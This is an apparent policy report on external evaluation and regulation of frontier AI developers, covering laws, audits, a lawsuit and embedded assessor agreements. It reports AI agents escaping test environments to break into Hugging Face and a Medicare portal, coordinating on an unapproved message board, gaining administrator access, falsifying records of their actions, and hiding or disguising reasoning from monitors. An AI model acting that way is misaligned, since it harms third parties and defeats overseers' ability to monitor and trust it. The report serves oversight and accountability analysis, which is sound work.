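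The report's redaction statement says that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. This tells readers more than visible redactions alone would, because it comes from people who had seen the missing material. But METR decided what counted as important, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark each removal. Companies could also have information about themselves anonymised. A fact that makes no difference to METR's view of the industry might matter a great deal to a customer who wants to know which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring.

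METR also disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report more credible in one way, since readers know where it is likely to be too gentle, but readers still can't tell how much stronger the criticism would otherwise have been.

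Any company could also leave METR's pilot without the public knowing, until it approved the use of its unpublished information. If 20 per cent of companies have a serious weakness, half of those leave when METR finds it, and no others leave, then only 11 per cent of the remaining companies will have one, and the published report will make the industry look safer than it is. This example doesn't show that any company did leave the pilot, and some might have refused to join without the option to leave privately. METR could keep most of the benefit of that option by publishing how many companies started and finished the next assessment, without naming those that left.

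## Which laws require testing or disclosure?

No law required Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to join METR's pilot or to stay in it. Most AI safety laws require companies to disclose known risks but not to test for unknown ones. Among European and American laws on the most powerful models, only the EU's AI Act directly requires developers to test them.

The table compares the AI Act and its Code of Practice with three state laws, a federal bill and a voluntary agreement. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028.

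| | Must the company test? | Must an outsider test or audit? | Who sees the results? | How fast must it report incidents? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Not under the Act; under the Code yes, with exceptions | The Commission; the public may get a summary | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
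| California SB 53 | Only as its own safety framework promises | No | The public, in summary; the state, for internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Only as its own framework promises | No | Much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only as its own framework promises | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
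| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As its framework promises, above a federal minimum | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, continuing assessment too | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department sees more | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | It promises to monitor its models | It promises an outside assessment of its controls | The company's board | No deadline | None |

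### The European testing duty

The AI Act's duty to test covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. AFP (2026) contrasted these binding rules with American policy. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government.

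Article 55 doesn't set a number of tests or days, and it doesn't require an outside tester. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

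Appendix 3.5 of that chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests. A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it can use as a reference. It can also proceed without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

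Both exceptions are sensible, because testing every small update from scratch would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an evaluator. But the developer compares the two models itself, and the shortage of evaluators could make the other exception common. Suppose 12 developers each need an evaluator for biological risks in the same quarter, and the four qualified organisations can take two jobs each. Four developers could then release their models without an outside test and still comply with the Code.

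A signatory that uses an exception must justify it to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. The public may never see the justification, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough to judge compliance, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for refusing access to a model is the same as for never testing it: €300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

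The Act gives deployers duties too, mainly when they use "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private ones, including lenders, must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. None of these duties requires a deployer to red-team the system. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

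### Promises that become law

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

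In effect, each developer writes its own testing duty. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 business days with every new model, then gives them 15 because a rival is about to release its own. The company has broken the law and could have to pay up to $1 million. Another company that promises outside tests "as appropriate" and commissions none has complied. A lawyer would therefore advise a new developer to use the vaguer wording.

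Legislators have reasons to regulate in this way. They can't predict which tests will matter in two years, and a fixed list could become as narrow as the American rule for testing bicycle brakes. The vaguer company also has to disclose in its release report that no outsider took part. It could lose business as a result, but that does nothing for people who aren't customers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes both states' laws as requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, based largely on documents the developers write themselves.

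Two other Californian bills concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct, including rules on their independence. Neither bill would have made a frontier developer commission a test, and neither was in force by early December 2026.

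### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this requirement takes it significantly further than the California and New York laws. The audits and the duty to publish a safety framework both begin in 2028.

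The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates the signed law, requires the auditor to report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Under these rules, an auditor would probably not have faulted OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 before AISI had verified the final safeguards, because OpenAI's framework left outside testing largely to the company's discretion.

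The audit could catch other failures, such as a company reporting a test it never finished, or summarising its employees' answers inaccurately, as METR found Anthropic had done. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

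Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions" and describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Under the engrossed text, the state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. So the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays, may be the only outsider who knows the full findings, unless the state obtains them in an investigation.

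Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If such a company could earn an extra $5 million by skipping a test it had promised and releasing two weeks early, it would profit even if it were certain to pay the fine. The published audit might deter it more than the fine if customers cared about the missing test.

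### Would the break-ins of 2026 count as incidents?

A short deadline matters only if the law covers the incident. Under California's law and the Illinois text, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

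OpenAI might have had to report the break-ins under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That part applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the second condition was met.

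The European Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is injured. But the AI Act regulates models that developers put on the European market, so it is less clear whether a company would have to report a break-in by an experimental model it hadn't released.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any "loss of control", even if no one is injured, but its list of definitions doesn't cover the phrase. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If the bill had been law and the break-in had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it wrote to the Australian agency. The report would have gone confidentially to a US Commerce Department official. Neither the bill's incident rules nor those in the Illinois text require developers to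 tell the victim.

In both texts, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Anthropic overlooked the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 for seven months, so under this rule it would not have missed the deadline during that time. A company could also avoid having to report incidents by searching its logs less often.

The public might hear little even about reported incidents. The Illinois text exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the first annual summary of anonymised, combined figures isn't due until January 2029. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly, but customers couldn't tell from such a summary which developer had lost control of its models.

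### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's main authors are Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but the House had not passed it by early December.

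The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would add a more demanding assessment for developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. This assessor could find a company's promises too weak even if the company had passed the compliance audit by keeping them.

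The assessor would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit or delay the report first. The report would have to describe any important limits on the assessor's access or scope. The government would therefore learn of a lost day like SecureBio's even if the evaluator chose not to publish it.

An assessor would find it hard to apply the bill's definition of adequate safety, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster were below 1 per cent. No existing test can measure such a chance precisely, so two honest assessors could easily disagree.

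The bill could also create a real testing duty. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These might include a minimum number of days for outside tests, but the bill wouldn't require the official to be that specific.

Its penalties are much heavier than those in Illinois, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. An incident report filed 26 days late could cost a developer $26 million. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. A developer that violated a suspension order could face fines of $10 million a day.

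The bill is weaker than the Illinois text in one respect, because its ban on false statements covers only inaccuracies that the developer knows about, and only in the report that accompanies a new model. This matters because the original bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets.

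Trahan has since changed her position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that her new version would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, but a Republican president could still veto the bill. If the present bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

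Other American proposals would require testing more directly. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the government for testing before selling them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A plan that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October 2026 would have independent auditors verify that a model met federal safeguards before its release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

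Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would require developers to test their frontier models, publish findings and get independent evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the bill would override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Because the bill would also bind its rivals, Anthropic's support doesn't show how much testing it would do without a law.

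### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

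On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and to prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess it independently, and a board committee must oversee the process and make sure problems are fixed.

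Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and decide the scope, length and access of the assessment. The Accord also sets no minimum standard for passing and no deadline for reporting incidents. The evaluator's report goes to the board committee, and the company decides whether anyone outside sees it. The agreement has no legal force, and some executives at the signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, didn't sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

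Although the Accord is vague, it promises that an outside assessor will judge whether a company's controls work as intended, which the Illinois audit doesn't require. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had fully followed its framework even if its controls didn't work. The Accord's promises may also have some indirect legal force, because many states prohibit businesses from misleading the public. A company that advertised outside assessments without commissioning any could be sued.

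### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is already using that kind of law against OpenAI, in the suit he filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, without adequate monitoring, not that it tested too little. If he is right, laws that require more tests of dangerous abilities will also need rules for running them safely.

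Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

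The complaint also concerns disclosure. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third at most. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, so the figures don't show that OpenAI hid more than 50 serious attacks. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing a list of the incidents with their dates, severity and consequences. Bonta says the company refused to give him details of every incident, and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

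OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri's statement contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas, but a judge can examine what OpenAI handed over. By early December, the case was less than a month old and Bonta's allegations remained unproven.

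The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but it could be much higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. Such an order could affect OpenAI's testing more than the fines would.

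### Cost, box-ticking and conflicting rules

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

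The auditor's fee is unlikely to be the main burden. A $5 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 1 per cent of its revenue, and a company with ten times that revenue 0.1 per cent. Delay could cost more, since a 20-day test at the end of development delays release by about a month. A testing requirement shared by competitors would delay them too, but not foreign developers it doesn't cover.

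Box-ticking audits are a more serious danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for depending on evaluation and audit methods that don't yet exist. The Illinois text likewise requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although auditors have very little experience of frontier AI. An auditor could confirm in an afternoon that a framework covered all ten topics on the state's list, but might need months to find out whether a test for sabotage would detect it. If either audit satisfied the law, many companies would prefer the cheaper one.

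Waiting for better methods could also delay them, because companies have little reason to pay for audit methods that nobody requires them to use. Illinois gives auditors until 2028 to prepare. It requires each auditor to publish its methodology, so other experts can point out where an audit was superficial.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also warns that state rules can conflict. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gives the example of online safety laws, which may require a company to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data it can collect to do so. The frontier AI laws conflict much less. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in practice, a national standard. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72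 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

New state laws could still diverge, which is the best argument for a single federal law. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to a three-year ban on state rules, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

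Trahan's new version would avoid such a ban by letting stronger state laws survive, but someone would have to decide which laws those were. For example, the federal law might require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state law might require one within 24 hours, but only if someone was hurt. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, and a developer might have to obey both laws until a court decided which was stronger.

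## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

No AI safety law now in force requires developers to host outside evaluators, but two developers have begun to do so voluntarily. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

Evaluators get much less access in an ordinary test than when they work inside the company. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it accessed the model over the internet, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. METR disclosed that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

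*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that outsiders can't properly judge how safely a company uses its own models from external tests, because that depends on the company's monitoring, permissions and working habits. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the copy would soon be out of date, and the evaluators would struggle to check its accuracy.

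Working inside the company can also be more secure. Remote evaluators need access keys that someone could steal, whereas embedded evaluators can use company laptops in a supervised room. This weakens a common argument for refusing access, because a developer that is afraid to send a sensitive model to a small nonprofit can invite the nonprofit's staff to test it on site.

### Seven design questions

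Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Question | Weakness in ordinary testing | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Tests of a model reveal little about how the company uses and controls it | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, and the model's alignment throughout its life |
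| How should they gather information? | They see what the developer chooses to send | Use of live systems, talks with staff, and documents, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long should they stay? | Short deadlines cut work off, and results go out of date | Continuously |
| When should they come? | The developer picks the moment | Until a continuous presence is feasible, regularly and after serious incidents or changes |
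| What terms should apply? | The developer can restrict access midway, and evaluators may fear lawsuits | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | The developer may block or delay the report | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Who must act on the findings? | Evaluators can warn the company but have no route to anyone with power over it | A named senior employee, then the board, and later a government body for the worst cases |

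Companies increasingly let AI agents write code and run experiments with little supervision, and rely on automated monitors to catch misbehaviour, so the scope of an evaluation matters. OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered more than 99.9 per cent of traffic, but the monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face because of a gap elsewhere in the system. An evaluator with access to the live system can find out what a coverage figure leaves out, since the figure can be accurate for one kind of activity and still mislead.

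Evaluators inside the company can also watch a model change during training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Charnock and colleagues warn that worrying behaviour can appear during training and then become invisible, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently, so a test of the finished model could miss it. The developer's own tests can miss it too. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

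Evaluators inside a company can compare what they learn from its systems, people and documents. Suppose the company's policy is to review every serious alert within an hour. An engineer might admit that alerts often wait a day, and the evaluator could check the logs to see how long they actually wait. But employees may speak more carefully when an evaluator is in the room, or move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluator can't see.

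An evaluator who spends three weeks at a company twice a year is absent for the other 46 weeks, and internal systems can change a lot in that time. A company that chooses when to invite the evaluator may also pick a time when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, which inspectors of food factories and nuclear materials use, would prevent this, but an AI company may need time to arrange supervision and laptops. The parties could agree that certain events trigger a visit, but often only the company will know when one has happened. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer keeping evaluators there permanently, as federal inspectors are at American nuclear plants and the largest banks. A permanent presence would cost more and tie up scarce experts.

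An exit clause would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings, as long as the public was told that the assessment had taken place. Nervous companies might agree to more assessments on those terms, but the public would learn least about the worst results. Some readers might also assume that a company had passed simply because it had been assessed.

Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would control the text and say whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. If it ignored a serious one, the evaluator could go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. How much this would achieve depends on whether such bodies are independent and powerful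 enough to overrule management.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

Anthropic announced its embedded programme in September 2026, but METR had tried the idea there in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor and restrict Anthropic's internal agents, and METR reported that the employee found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account. According to a summary on the website 4o4-ai, METR said none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

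METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed it, which makes it some of the best evidence for embedded assessment. But one person looked at part of one company's defences, and METR and Anthropic only tentatively planned a follow-up. Anthropic received a 26-page report, a subset of METR's staff received a redacted version, and the public got a short post. METR's public account doesn't mention a procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw.

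The second case was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked in OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused on 7 to 13 July and found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. One of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

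The investigators had planned to visit OpenAI for two days. After they found limitations in the data, OpenAI agreed to two more visits so they could ask how it had assembled the datasets and request a fuller set of transcripts. An outside team given a fixed set of records might not have noticed that anything was missing.

Even so, the investigators could not question the main model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. With roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation. Those agents had also falsified records of their own actions, which affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts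 reviewed. The report therefore gives stronger evidence about what happened in one week of July than about whether the same models would do it again in other circumstances.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers had no such assurance about another exercise at OpenAI that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents, CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI laptops never left the building.

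METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore could not check the fixes or whether the summary was complete. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

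### The agreements of October and November 2026

After these exercises, but before METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks, laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

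The details were harder to agree on. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

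The table compares that agreement with Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. Of OpenAI's new assessors, Apollo has published the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to four agreed claims |
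| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Agreed models and periods only; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
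| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publishing what staff say | No separate restriction reported | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Explaining the limits | METR may describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo may say how redactions, or a refusal to confirm a statement, affect its conclusions |

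Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds access like an employee's. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

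Anthropic also named four conditions that evaluators of frontier models should meet: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its own lowest tier doesn't meet the publishing condition. A narrow first review may be a reasonable way to build trust, but until SecureBio moves to a higher tier, the public can't rely on hearing what it finds about biological weapons, one of the gravest risks in the report.

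METR has since published reviews of two other sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic published the report before it announced METR's new access, so the reviews can't show how much that access adds.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each for a defined task. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again. Transluce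 will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies models' internal calculations. OpenAI says Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as independent scrutiny, as it might METR's or Apollo's work.

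### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

"Employee-like access" is a vague phrase, and employees can't open every file either. A fair test is whether an evaluator can do what an OpenAI researcher with a similar job could do. OpenAI comes fairly close on models and data. It is giving its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

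The assessors have much less contact with staff than OpenAI's own researchers do. A researcher who finds a strange result can ask any colleague about it and read the messages in which a team discussed it. None of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee without approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

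This rule would make it harder for an employee to warn Apollo about her own manager, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation before it properly began. She might be especially reluctant to speak so soon after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was METR's main contact. Private interviews, which METR asked for in October, would help most with this problem.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. These concessions are useful, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request.

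Altman's pledge therefore remains unmet, at least in this first phase. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he welcomed the programme and OpenAI's choice of evaluators. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as part of its White House Accord commitments, without mentioning the pledge. The programme plausibly meets the Accord's much weaker standard, which lets the company decide scope and access. Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights, and a later phase could still deliver what Altman promised. Anthropic's terms are closer to employee access, though they exclude details of model architecture.

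### Redaction, "veto" and meta-transparency

OpenAI had the power to block publication of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and of evaluators' research under its 2025 contract excerpts. Anthropic can block publication of SecureBio's review. OpenAI's rights over Apollo's reports don't amount to a veto, because Apollo can publish its conclusions even if OpenAI dislikes them.

OpenAI has something close to a veto over parts of the evidence. Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Its evidence consists of 40 training examples and an engineer's remark that the team had known about the problem for weeks. OpenAI could redact the examples as confidential and decline to confirm the remark. Apollo could still publish its conclusion, but readers would have to take it on trust. They would not learn about the remark unless Apollo could establish the same fact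 another way. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable gives some protection. But embarrassing evidence is often also confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a permissible reason to redact it. Anthropic's narrower, predefined categories should leave less room for this, depending on how broadly the company interprets "commercially sensitive".

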